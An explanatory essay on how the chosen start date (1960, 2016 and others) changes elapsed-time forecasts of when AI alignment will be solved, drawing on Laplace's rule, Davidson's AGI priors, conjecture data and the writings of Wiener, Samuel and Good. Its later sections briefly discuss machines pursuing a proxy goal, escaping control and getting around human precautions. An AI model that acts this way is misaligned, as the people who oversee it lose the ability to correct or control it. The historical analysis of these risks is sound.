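# When did alignment become an open problem? Choosing the start date for elapsed-time forecasts

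## Why an elapsed-time forecast needs a start date

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. It remains open. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a 2023 scholarly history, describes it as unsolved. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some of the problem's biggest parts are unsolved, but also mentions a researcher who thinks current strategies will be enough.

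An elapsed-time forecast estimates when someone will solve a problem mainly from how long it has stayed unsolved. It doesn't require an opinion about how close researchers are to a solution, which makes it attractive when experts disagree about that. But it does require a start date. For alignment, the candidates include 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published an early statement of the problem, and the mid-2010s, when research groups wrote agendas for solving it. At the end of 2026, alignment has been unsolved for 66 years if the count begins in 1960 and for 10 years if it begins in 2016. The simplest rule gives a 13% chance of a solution by the end of 2036 with the 1960 start date and a 50% chance with the 2016 one, although the state of the research is the same in both cases.

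No published forecast appears to apply such a rule to alignment, so the alignment percentages here are original calculations using formulas that other people devised for other questions. Published estimates of how long alignment will take rest on different evidence. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligent system built that year would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point of that risk, which gave him an estimate of roughly 50 years. His estimate doesn't use the date the research began, and it reflects past work only through his guess that the risk in 2022 was 50% and not 90% or more.

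*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, comes nearer to an elapsed-time forecast. It counts 25 years from a text that the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2001, and uses the figure to reject the idea that the problem is trivial. To judge how hard the problem is, it estimates that 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work have been done so far (bounds that come from chatbots' estimates), compares this with the work that went into steam-engine safety and the Apollo programme, and guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. In *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, a question about superintelligence alignment on the forecasting site Metaculus, 218 forecasters put the chance of such an announcement by June 30, 2027 at 1%. That figure pools people's judgement about one company and didn't require a start date.

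### Laplace's rule and the unit of time

The rules that do need a start date descend from a puzzle of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked what chance someone should give to a sunrise tomorrow if they know only that the sun has risen on each of the n days so far. Three sunrises plainly don't justify certainty, which is what the observed frequency of n out of n would imply. Laplace instead assumed that every day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each sunrise then shifts belief towards higher values of p. After n sunrises the average value of p is (n+1)/(n+2), so the chance that the sun doesn't rise the next day is 1/(n+2).

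An easy way to remember the formula is to add two imaginary days to the real ones, one with a sunrise and one without. According to the philosopher of science John D. Norton, Laplace placed the beginning of history five thousand years back, or about 1.8 million days, and used the formula to set betting odds of about 1.8 million to one on the next sunrise.

For an unsolved problem each year is a trial, a solution is a success, and n years have gone by without one. The chance of a solution next year is 1/(n+2). To find the chance over t years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them:

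(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+t)/(n+t+1) = (n+1)/(n+t+1)

Everything in the middle cancels, and the chance of at least one success is what remains, t/(n+t+1).

Research has no natural unit of time to count as one trial, as the day is for sunrises, and the choice of unit changes the forecast. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with a chief seismologist and her assistant, who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. The chief treats the decade as one failed trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Her assistant treats it as ten failed one-year trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. They disagree because Laplace's rule gives each trial a 50% chance of success before any observation, whatever the trial's length. The chief therefore started with a 50% chance of an earthquake within a decade, and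 her assistant started with 91%. In general, shorter trials imply a higher starting probability that the event will happen soon.

The way out is to keep cutting. Divide each year into m equal slices, so that n years without success become mn failed trials and the next t years contain mt more. Laplace's rule then gives mt/(mn+mt+1), which is the same as t/(n+t+1/m). As the slices shrink, 1/m goes to zero and leaves

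chance of success within t years = t/(n+t)

This is Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule. A forecaster who measures in months multiplies both n and t by twelve, and the twelves cancel.

For alignment, the formula gives 10/76 with a 1960 start and 10/20 with a 2016 start, which are the 13% and 50% in the opening. The chance reaches one half when t equals n, so the median remaining time always equals the time already elapsed. The even-chance date is therefore the end of 2092 with a 1960 start and the end of 2036 with a 2016 start.

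Sevilla and Erdil trace the rule's optimism to a "virtual success", an imaginary success that they add to the starting belief and not to the record. They add it because their initial starting belief, which favours no unit of time, gives a chance of exactly zero for future success when the record contains no successes. The addition makes very low rates of success unlikely from the outset. They warn that the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record so far is short, which is a fair description of alignment counted from 2016.

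### The Lindy effect and the typical moment

A median remaining time equal to the elapsed time is one form of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have more time left. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) derives it from a constant but unknown rate of ending, k, where every value from zero up to some maximum K is equally likely. For a known k, the chance that the thing still exists after x years is e^(−kx). Averaged over all values of k, this chance becomes (1 − e^(−Kx))/(Kx), which is very nearly 1/(Kx) for long periods. Something that has lasted n years therefore has a chance of n/(n+t) of lasting t more years and a chance of t/(n+t) of ending within them, which is the time-invariant rule derived without slicing.

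In Ord's derivation, the rate k stays constant, but the observer's estimate of it falls as the years pass, because high rates become harder to believe. If a problem has stayed open for 66 years, that is evidence that it was hard all along, not that it has grown harder. But years in which nobody tried to solve the problem, or nobody could have solved it, carry no information about k, which is why the forecast needs a start date.

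Ord shows that some version of the effect still holds if the rate grows as a power of time, provided its overall scale is unknown. If the yearly chance of a solution rises in proportion to the years since work began, then after 20 years the chance of a solution within the next ten is 1 − (20/30)², or 56%, compared with 33% at a constant rate. Growing effort therefore makes the forecast more hopeful. It also makes the start date matter more, because that date now determines both the length of the record and how fast the chance is assumed to rise.

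Ord takes a different argument for the same rule from the physicist Richard Gott. If the present is not a special moment in a thing's life, there is a 50% chance that we are in the first half of that life, so the median remaining time is again the time elapsed. Gott used this kind of reasoning on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when he predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

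Ord points out that such estimates are too high as often as they are too low, whatever the true distribution of lifetimes, but that this does not make them good. For example, the method would give a five-year-old another five years to live, which is uselessly low, and a ninety-year-old another ninety, which is uselessly high.

The assumption that we are asking at a typical moment is also doubtful if the number of people asking has grown. A reader commented under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about forecasts of human-level AI, that if the number of people interested in the question grows exponentially until the event, a randomly chosen one should expect to live near the end of the wait. The median asker lives just one doubling time before the event. McAleese notes that the number of alignment researchers has grown too. I would not shorten the alignment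 forecast much for this reason, though. People may be entering the field because AI systems are becoming more capable, and that could happen without alignment getting any closer to being solved.

All these derivations also assume that people can try again after a failed year. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about artificial superintelligence (ASI), attributes part of the difficulty to mistakes being lethal. If one failure could end all attempts, t/(n+t) gives the ten-year chance of a solution only on the condition that the attempts continue.

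### Semi-informative priors

The trouble with short records led to a more general rule. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He began with Laplace's rule and found that it would have given the founders of AI a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. Those odds are too high for an ambitious research project. Years of failure lower the forecast, but it remains too high because it started too high. The time-invariant rule is even more overconfident, giving a 91% chance of success within the next ten years when applied one year after the start date, and certainty when applied on the start date itself.

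Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability and writes as 1/N, from experience with comparable problems. This gives a semi-informative prior, a starting belief that uses a little outside knowledge. The forecaster also chooses a number of virtual successes. The higher this number, the more slowly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanatory article on the report, gives the example of a first-year chance of 1/100. With one virtual success, 100 failed years lower it to 1/200. With ten, the same 100 years lower it only to 1/110. Davidson mostly uses one virtual success, as do the formulas below.

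After n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N+n). The cancellation that worked for Laplace's rule works here too and gives

chance of success within t more years = t/(N+n+t−1)

chance of having seen n failures in a row = (N−1)/(N−1+n)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The second formula gives one half when n = N−1, so a first-trial probability of 1/100 means an even chance of success within 99 years of starting work. Calculating this period is probably the easiest way to judge whether a value of N is sensible.

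This version also avoids the problem of the two seismologists, provided the forecaster sets the chance of success over a stated period and calculates N from it. If comparable problems suggest a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, N is 181 with yearly trials and 2,161 with monthly trials. After 20 years of failure, both trial lengths give a 4.8% chance of success in the next ten years.

Suppose, for example, that laboratories began looking for a vaccine at the end of 2006 and still lack it at the end of 2026, so n = 20. The time-invariant rule gives a 10/30, or 33%, chance of finding it within the next ten years. The semi-informative prior gives the following.

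| First-trial probability | Chance of 20 failures in a row | Ten-year chance after them |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 5% | 32% |
| 1/50 | 71% | 13% |
| 1/100 | 83% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 94% | 3% |

A forecaster can also use the middle column to weigh 1/2 against 1/100. If she began with equal trust in both, she should have lost most of her trust in 1/2 by now, because 20 failures were very unlikely on that view. Her odds in favour of 1/100 are 83 to 5, or about 17 to 1, and her combined ten-year chance is 9%. Twenty failures are unsurprising on either 1/100 or 1/300, so the choice between those two has to rest on evidence about comparable problems.

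If the count should have begun ten years earlier, in 1996, the forecast from the time-invariant rule falls from 33% to 25%, while the forecast from the semi-informative prior with 1/100 falls only from 7.8% to 7.2%. If the right date is 2016, the two forecasts are 50% and 8.4%. The start date therefore matters less the harder the forecaster thought the problem was before looking at the record, because someone who expected a wait of a century learns little from ten more or fewer years of failure.

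### What "start" can mean

The example took for granted that everyone knows when the search for the vaccine began. Usually several dates have some claim to it.

One possible start date is when somebody first stated the problem. Physicians, for example, may have called for a vaccine in print decades before any laboratory looked for one. This date is often the easiest to document. It also tends to give the longest elapsed time, but in many of the added years almost nobody could have solved the problem.

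The first sustained work on the problem usually comes later. It fits the idea of a trial better, because a year in which nobody worked on the problem can hardly count as a failed attempt. But it is harder to date, because even one enthusiast working in the evenings is doing some work, and the forecaster has to decide how much effort makes a year count.

Laboratories may also have worked hard before success was possible, for instance because nobody yet knew how to grow the pathogen outside the body. On that view, the count should begin when success became possible. But people tend to learn what success required only after they succeed, so for an unsolved problem the choice of this date depends partly on a theory about the solution.

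The problem may also have changed. If the pathogen has mutated so much that a vaccine against the old strain would be useless, the laboratories now have a different task, and the count might begin when somebody first stated it. Whether the old failures are still relevant depends on how much the two strains have in common.

Davidson's report gives a criterion for choosing among such dates. He defines the start date, which he calls the regime start-time, as a time before which failure provides very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. A date doesn't meet this criterion just by being first. The criterion also rules out dates that are too late. If laboratories had been using the same methods against the same strain since 2006, a count from 2016 would ignore ten informative years, and the resulting forecast would be too high.

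By itself, though, the criterion does not rule out dates that are too early. The lack of a vaccine before the year 1000 is also very weak evidence about the chance of finding one now, but counting from then would be absurd. It would put the ten-year chance at 1%, because the formula would treat a thousand years of medieval and early modern medicine as trials with the same chance of success as this year's. Davidson faces the same problem with ancient start dates for AGI and addresses it by giving less weight to years in which technology advanced slowly.

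A start date therefore has to meet two conditions. Failure before it should be little evidence about the chance of success after it, and in each year after it, a solution should have had roughly the same chance as it has now. Often neither condition will be clearly met or clearly unmet. If the early years provide some evidence but less than the recent ones, a forecaster can count each early year as a fraction of a year, and the dispute is then about how large that fraction should be.

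## How start dates were chosen for artificial general intelligence and for mathematical conjectures

On a loose enough reading, people have pursued AGI since antiquity, so Davidson had to choose a start date. His 2021 report estimated the chance that someone would build AGI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had by the end of 2020, and repeated the calculation for five start dates. He left out all evidence about how close AI systems had come to AGI, so his percentages show how the method behaves and shouldn't be used as current odds.

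### Five start dates for AGI

He mainly uses 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most accounts treat as the start of AI research. He takes the start date to be when serious research began, and AGI was one of the field's central aims from the beginning.

The case for a 2000 start date is based on hardware. Around then, $1 billion could first buy machines that performed 10^15 operations a second, a rough estimate of what it takes to match the human brain. Someone who thinks AGI needs that much computing power will believe it had no realistic chance before 2000, so failure in those years won't change their forecast.

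The other start dates are earlier. The first digital computer dates from 1945, and around 1650 philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. For 5000 BC, he imagines someone arguing that people have tried to automate parts of their work since society began, and that because AGI would automate all of it, they have always been attempting what AI researchers attempt now.

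In the terms used for the vaccine example, 1956 is when sustained work began and 2000 is when success became possible. The 1650 and 5000 BC dates require defining the problem so broadly that much older activity counts as work on it. These start dates give the following chances of AGI by 2036.

| Start date | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
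| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Each figure comes from the semi-informative prior formula, with 16 years remaining. A 1956 start date gives 64 failed years, so a first-trial probability of 1/50 yields 16/(50+64+15), or 12%. In the last row, the first-trial probability hardly matters because some 7,000 failures outweigh any belief the forecaster started with.

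### Counting early years as fractions

The 5000 BC row is absurd for the same reason as a vaccine count that begins in the year 1000. Davidson fixes this by weighting each year, using three alternative measures. The first is world population, on the assumption that twice as many people make twice as much technological progress. The second is the growth rate of the world economy, which tracks technology better but is harder to measure for ancient times. The third is the growth of French income per person, a stand-in for technological progress in the leading countries. He chose France because it has usable data and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times.

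He scales the weights so that an average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial. A year with a tenth of that period's average economic growth counts as a tenth of a trial. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 together count as between 139 and 220 trials, or 2–3% of a trial per year on average.

| First-trial probability | No trials before 1956 | Weighted by population (168 trials) | Weighted by economic growth (220 trials) | Weighted by technological progress (139 trials) |
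|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 6.4% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Counting the early years at all roughly halves the forecast at 1/100, while the choice among the three measures makes little difference.

Moving the start date earlier also has the same effect as lowering the first-trial probability. The formula adds N to the number of failures, so only their sum affects the result. A forecaster who starts in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and counts 139 weighted failures before 1956 has the same beliefs in 1956 as one who starts that year with 1/239. Much of the argument about ancient start dates is therefore about how hard AGI should have looked in 1956. Davidson accordingly suggests that people who take very early dates seriously can keep 1956 and lower the first-trial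 probability.

### When the start date matters little

He concludes that the start date has little effect on the forecast if the first-trial probability is below 1/100, and even less if it is below 1/300. His range for AGI is 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. In his final central estimate, he gives 85% weight to 1956 and 15% to 2000.

Under the formula, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 multiplies the forecast by (N+79)/(N+35). That factor is 2.2 for Laplace's rule, 1.5 for a first-trial probability of 1/50, 1.3 for 1/100 and 1.1 for 1/300. So even at 1/100, the top of Davidson's range, the later date raises the forecast by a third. A low first-trial probability also does little to limit the effect of the start date when the possible dates are centuries apart. At 1/300, counting from 1650 instead of 1956 cuts the forecast from 4.2% to 2.3%, because the 306 extra years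 are about as many as the years of failure the forecaster expected anyway.

The conclusion also depends on treating each calendar year as one trial. He also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. If the field grows unusually fast, more trials fit into each year, so the failures up to 2020 are more surprising and ignoring some of them changes the estimate more. On this definition, a start date of 2000 raises his central estimate from 8% to 10% and his high estimate from 15% to 25%.

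A late start date also reduces how much past failures count against an optimistic forecast. Davidson considers a forecaster who gives equal weight to two rules. One counts calendar years from 1956, with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The other counts growth in research and assumes that the number of researchers rises by 21% a year. If the second rule also starts in 1956, its weight falls from 50% to 38% by 2020, because AGI by then was more likely under that rule than under the first. If it starts in 2000, its weight falls only to 48%. The late date discards most of the failures that would have counted against the rule, so it has to be justified on grounds other than the record.

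Setting the first-trial probability also involves choosing start dates. The comparison he finds most informative is with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. That figure depends on when work on each technology is judged to have begun. Earlier dates would have made the technologies appear to take longer, and so suggested a lower first-trial probability for AGI.

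### Is there a first trial?

A reader who replied to Epoch AI's article explaining the report rejected the whole model. The reader argued that, in hindsight, the earliest attempts at any particular invention had almost no chance of complete success, and later attempts had little more until the prerequisites were in place and success became nearly inevitable. On this view, no year is clearly the "first trial", and the probability of success in the first trial can't be used to estimate the probability in later years.

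Another reader answered with Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, in which he tested thousands of plant materials by trial and error and could have found a good one at any point. The objector replied that this search was only a short stretch near the end of the work. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even if thousands of them had worked for centuries, and Edison's bulb came nearly a hundred years after the first research prototype. The objector would start the count in the early 18th century, when an immense effort might have succeeded. That start date is reasonable, but choosing it requires knowing how light bulbs work.

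Davidson anticipated the objection and concedes that AGI was never going to appear in the first few years of research. One remedy he offers is to move the start date, so that a forecaster who thinks the first ten years had no chance of success can count from 1966. He admits that this is rough, because the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero in 1966.

He also built models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. But after 20 to 50 years of research, it is within a factor of two of the chance in the simpler model. The forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing, and after decades of work only one may remain.

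His fullest defence, in Appendix 12, does not use trials. He treats the forecast as a probability distribution over the total time AGI will take, and asks whether a differently shaped distribution would change the result. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, his usual distribution gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, and one in which failures never lower the yearly chance gives 5.2%. With 1/100, the figures are 8.9% and 15%. He expects other reasonable distributions to change the forecast by less than a factor of two, as long as the forecaster has no reason to single out the years from 2020 to 2036. But he calls the argument less than watertight, and lists eleven other distributions that he inspected only quickly.

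This answer works well for a forecaster who knows nothing about what remains to be done, but poorly for one who knows something about it. In one of Davidson's examples, which uses Laplace's rule with a 1956 start date, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if AGI requires one more achievement and 0.8% if it requires three independent ones.

With a first-trial probability of 1/100, choosing 1956 rather than 2000 as the start date changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. A forecaster who accepts the defence should not make much of that difference.

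### Conjectures and their recorded dates

Mathematical conjectures avoid many of these difficulties because the year each was posed is known, its statement stays the same, and other mathematicians can check a proof. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists several conjectures with the years they were posed and proved. The Heawood conjecture dates from 1890, and Gerhard Ringel and John Youngs proved it 78 years later, in 1968. The Weil conjectures took 24 years, from 1949 to 1973, and the Adams conjecture took eight, from 1963 to 1971.

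With enough such dates, researchers can measure how long problems of this kind stay open. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page on the website of the research group AI Impacts, Bergal used conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The method also includes unsolved conjectures, using the time each has been open so far. The share still unsolved halves about every 117 years. Davidson converts this into a 1/170 chance per year that a conjecture is resolved, and uses it as one of his comparisons for AGI. He considers the data better than for any of his other comparisons, but the comparison the least informative, because he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

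If Bergal's curve is right, every open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being settled in the next ten years, regardless of its age. The time-invariant rule gives a ten-year-old conjecture a 50% chance and a 200-year-old one a 5% chance. If every problem of some kind had the same known yearly chance of solution, a forecaster would not need a start date. Elapsed time is informative only if problems differ in difficulty, or if nobody knows how difficult they are.

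But the curve may be misleading. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and that hard conjectures may become better known than easy ones.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, began with about 160 conjectures from Wikipedia and dropped 16 because they couldn't establish the exact years. Mathematicians had settled 60 of the remaining 144. A constant chance of about 1% a year that a conjecture would be settled fitted the data reasonably well, which implies an average wait of about 100 years. Bergal's curve, based on a similar list, implies about 170 years.

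Hisano and Sornette themselves doubt that the data support any firm conclusion, and their paper was retitled *Challenges to the assessment of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* when it appeared in a journal (2014). The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in step with world population. Most conjectures on the list are therefore fairly young, and a young conjecture can count as solved only if the proof came quickly, which makes the typical wait look shorter than it is. But many conjectures that were solved within a few years or decades probably never became famous enough to get on the list, which has the opposite effect. The number of mathematicians has also grown, so even in mathematics it is doubtful that a problem has a constant yearly chance of being solved.

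They still offered one forecast, a 41% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. An earlier New Scientist article had put the chance at about 50%, based on 18 solved problems and no unsolved ones.

Hisano and Sornette don't show how they calculated 41%, but a constant 1% chance of a solution each year gives that figure for the 53 years between 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, and 2024. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, and the same rate gives only 11% for the remaining 12. If that is how they reached the figure, they gave the probability as of 1971, not 2012. An elapsed-time forecast has to count the years since the start date as failures already seen.

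### Testing Laplace's rule on open conjectures

These studies are retrospective, but Sempere (2023) set up a forward-looking test in *Measure is unceasing*. He collected 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia with the years they were posed, and applied Laplace's rule to each, treating each year as one trial. He approximated the years he couldn't find, and used the date of the older formulation when two problems were equivalent. He then simulated how many of these conjectures mathematicians would settle.

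| Period from January 2023 | 90% interval | 98% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6–16 | 4–18 |
| 5 years | 11–24 | 9–27 |
| 10 years | 23–40 | 20–43 |

Sempere planned to count the solutions after each period and to trust the rule less if the number fell outside its 99% interval. The first count was due in January 2026, but he doesn't appear to have published one.

A count of the conjectures settled over ten years could still distinguish between the two views of elapsed time. At Bergal's rate, mathematicians would settle about 12 of the 206 conjectures in that time, and at Hisano and Sornette's rate about 20. The middle of the interval from Laplace's rule is about 31. A count near 12 would suggest that the rule is too optimistic about young problems, which would cast doubt on any forecast that relies on a recent start date.

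The result would carry less weight than one from 206 independent cases. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out to Sempere that the fates of different conjectures are probably correlated. A change that helps mathematicians with one problem may help with many, so the experiment is a bit like a single draw. Sempere agreed but still expected to learn something. He also said he had come to like the rule less, because it may miss the inner structure of what it is used to predict.

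Another reply raised the start-date problem within mathematics. Squaring the circle was an open problem from ancient times until 1882, but the reader questioned whether mathematicians had really been working on it throughout. Even when a problem has a recorded date and a fixed statement, people may not have seriously attempted it in every year since.

### What alignment lacks

Alignment has no recorded start date, and the candidate dates are more than half a century apart. Mathematical conjectures are easier to date, though Hisano and Sornette had to drop a tenth of theirs because the exact years were missing. AGI's start date is also more settled than alignment's, since most people accept 1956 as the beginning of a field that had AGI among its aims.

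Alignment also has no agreed test of success comparable to a proof that other mathematicians can check. Two forecasters could accept the same start date and still disagree about whether alignment had been solved. And because alignment is a single problem, forecasters can't estimate its yearly chance of being solved by counting how many of 206 similar problems are solved in a decade, unless they first decide which problems are similar.

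A conjecture's fixed statement is probably the hardest advantage to replace when dating alignment. Sempere could use the older of two equivalent formulations because mathematicians can prove that two statements are equivalent. Nobody can prove that the problem Wiener described in 1960 is the one alignment researchers work on now, so that has to be judged from what he wrote.

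## Wiener in 1960 and Good in 1965: the problem is stated

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, first gave his warning in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published a version on 6 May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, which many people took to mean that a machine must always remain under its maker's control. Wiener thought checkers-playing machines had already proved them wrong.

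### A machine that beats its programmer

The simplest game-playing machine of the time gave each possible move a score. Its programmer chose numerical weights for factors such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces, and the machine played the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stopped playing from time to time, used the record of earlier games to work out which weights best fitted the games won as opposed to those lost or drawn, and continued with the new weights. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a machine could clearly outplay its programmer.

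He concluded that these machines had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control". The programmer still chose which factors the machine considered, and the aim of winning never changed. But the programmer could no longer foresee the machine's tactics, or even how it would weigh those factors.

Wiener argued that a machine doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to escape their control, because it may be too fast for them. People may be able to understand everything it does, but only long after it has finished, just as a driver may see a wall and still hit it before he can stop the car. To prevent disasters, people's understanding of their machines would therefore have to develop as fast as the machines' performance. He also compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but can't stand because he doesn't feel his body's position. Similarly, an operator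 with a working off switch can't control the machine if he doesn't know when to use the switch.

Two of Wiener's examples are about machines that follow the wrong instructions well. He expected that learning machines would one day control the launch of weapons in a "push-button war". The machines would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars for them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, a machine might find a policy that won the game but sacrificed national survival. In the other example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the factory has made so many bottles nobody will buy that he goes bankrupt.

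Wiener saw the same danger in old stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener concluded from such stories, in the sentence people now quote most often, that if we use a machine that acts too fast for us to intervene, we need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

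### How much of today's problem the article contains

That sentence states the first half of the alignment problem, making a machine do what people intend. The war game adds a difficulty that designers still face, because they often have to train a system on a substitute for the situation they care about. Wiener also saw that learning makes a machine harder to understand, and that people want conflicting things from it. He compared this to a slaveholder wanting a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, when "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

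Wiener covers the second half of the problem, controlling systems more capable than their makers, only in outline. He warns that machines might come to dominate people as they improve, but he also expects the brain to remain superior at some level for a long time. The machines in his main examples do harm because they are fast and literal. None deceives its operators or resists being switched off. He doesn't consider that training might leave a machine with a purpose nobody chose, which later became a central worry.

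Wiener also doesn't ask whose purpose should count. He writes of what "we" desire, whereas *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* defines alignment relative to a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

The article contains almost nothing about how to solve the problem. Wiener doesn't explain how anyone could check that a purpose is the right one. He ends by asking scientists to imagine where their new powers may lead and by rejecting the assumption that faster progress is always better.

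### Samuel's denial

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in Science on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces parts of the reply. Samuel denied that a machine has a will and insisted that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", which was the assumption Wiener had attacked. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. He thought that to believe otherwise was to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

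Most of Samuel's argument does not undermine Wiener's examples. A bottle factory can bankrupt its owner without having a will of its own. The subsidiary intentions Samuel describes are enough, because an owner who asks for maximum output has also asked, without noticing, for bottles that nobody will buy.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether the person who writes the rules controls what follows from them. Burck (1964) reported in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel's program now consistently beat him, because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an analysis that would take a man years. Wiener had started from much the same observation. But Samuel concluded that people would stay in control, because a machine could do nothing until somebody had shown it how to proceed, and because people's control would grow with their understanding.

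He allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. But he guessed that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. His confidence therefore depended partly on a forecast about technology.

Samuel didn't change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) reviewed a 1952 paper by Wiener. He accused Wiener of developing an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation in later years and judged those fears "largely unjustified", but conceded that computers had advanced in ways Wiener could not have foreseen.

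A draft of the same review suggests that Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than this implies. In it, Samuel (1981) quoted Wiener's 1952 view that the danger of machines comes not from an independent will but from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which the machines embody, and added that this conclusion was still valid. That view also fairly describes what goes wrong in the bottle factory. Samuel would probably have blamed the owner, but the owner would still have needed a way to avoid the mistake.

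Samuel's denial doesn't show that the problem was closed. A problem can exist without experts agreeing that it does, and Samuel offered no method for ensuring that a programmer's instructions match what the programmer wants. But an elapsed-time forecast counts each year as an attempt, and people who believe there is nothing to solve are unlikely to try.

The history of checkers shows how this can mislead a forecaster. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's program was never as good as claimed, but it left people with the false impression that checkers was solved. Researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years. Anyone who counted those years as failed attempts would have overestimated the game's difficulty.

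Samuel was only one expert, and others took some of Wiener's concerns seriously. Burck describes an article in Science by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who warned that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge. They also wanted people to determine better "what we want from the machines" before relying on them for decisions about human affairs. Burck thought their case was one-sided but made a valid point, and he added that military and computer experts were already studying the problems raised by the machines' speed. Some work on that part of the problem may therefore have been under way by 1964.

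### Good's condition

The British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", supplied much of what Wiener's article lacked. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* quotes its best-known passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

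In principle, the operators of Wiener's machines could regain control by slowing the machines down or studying them for longer. Good's argument adds the second half of the alignment problem, because it concerns a machine that is better than people at every kind of thinking. Neither remedy would be reliable against such a machine, since it would also be better at finding ways around people's precautions.

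But he mentions control only as a condition for his conclusion about inventions, and he proposes no programme for meeting it. He leaves the machine to provide the method, which is close to circular, because a machine that willingly tells people how to control it is already fairly docile. The idea could still work in stages, if people could make a slightly docile machine and use its advice to build a more docile successor, but they would have to make the first one without such help.

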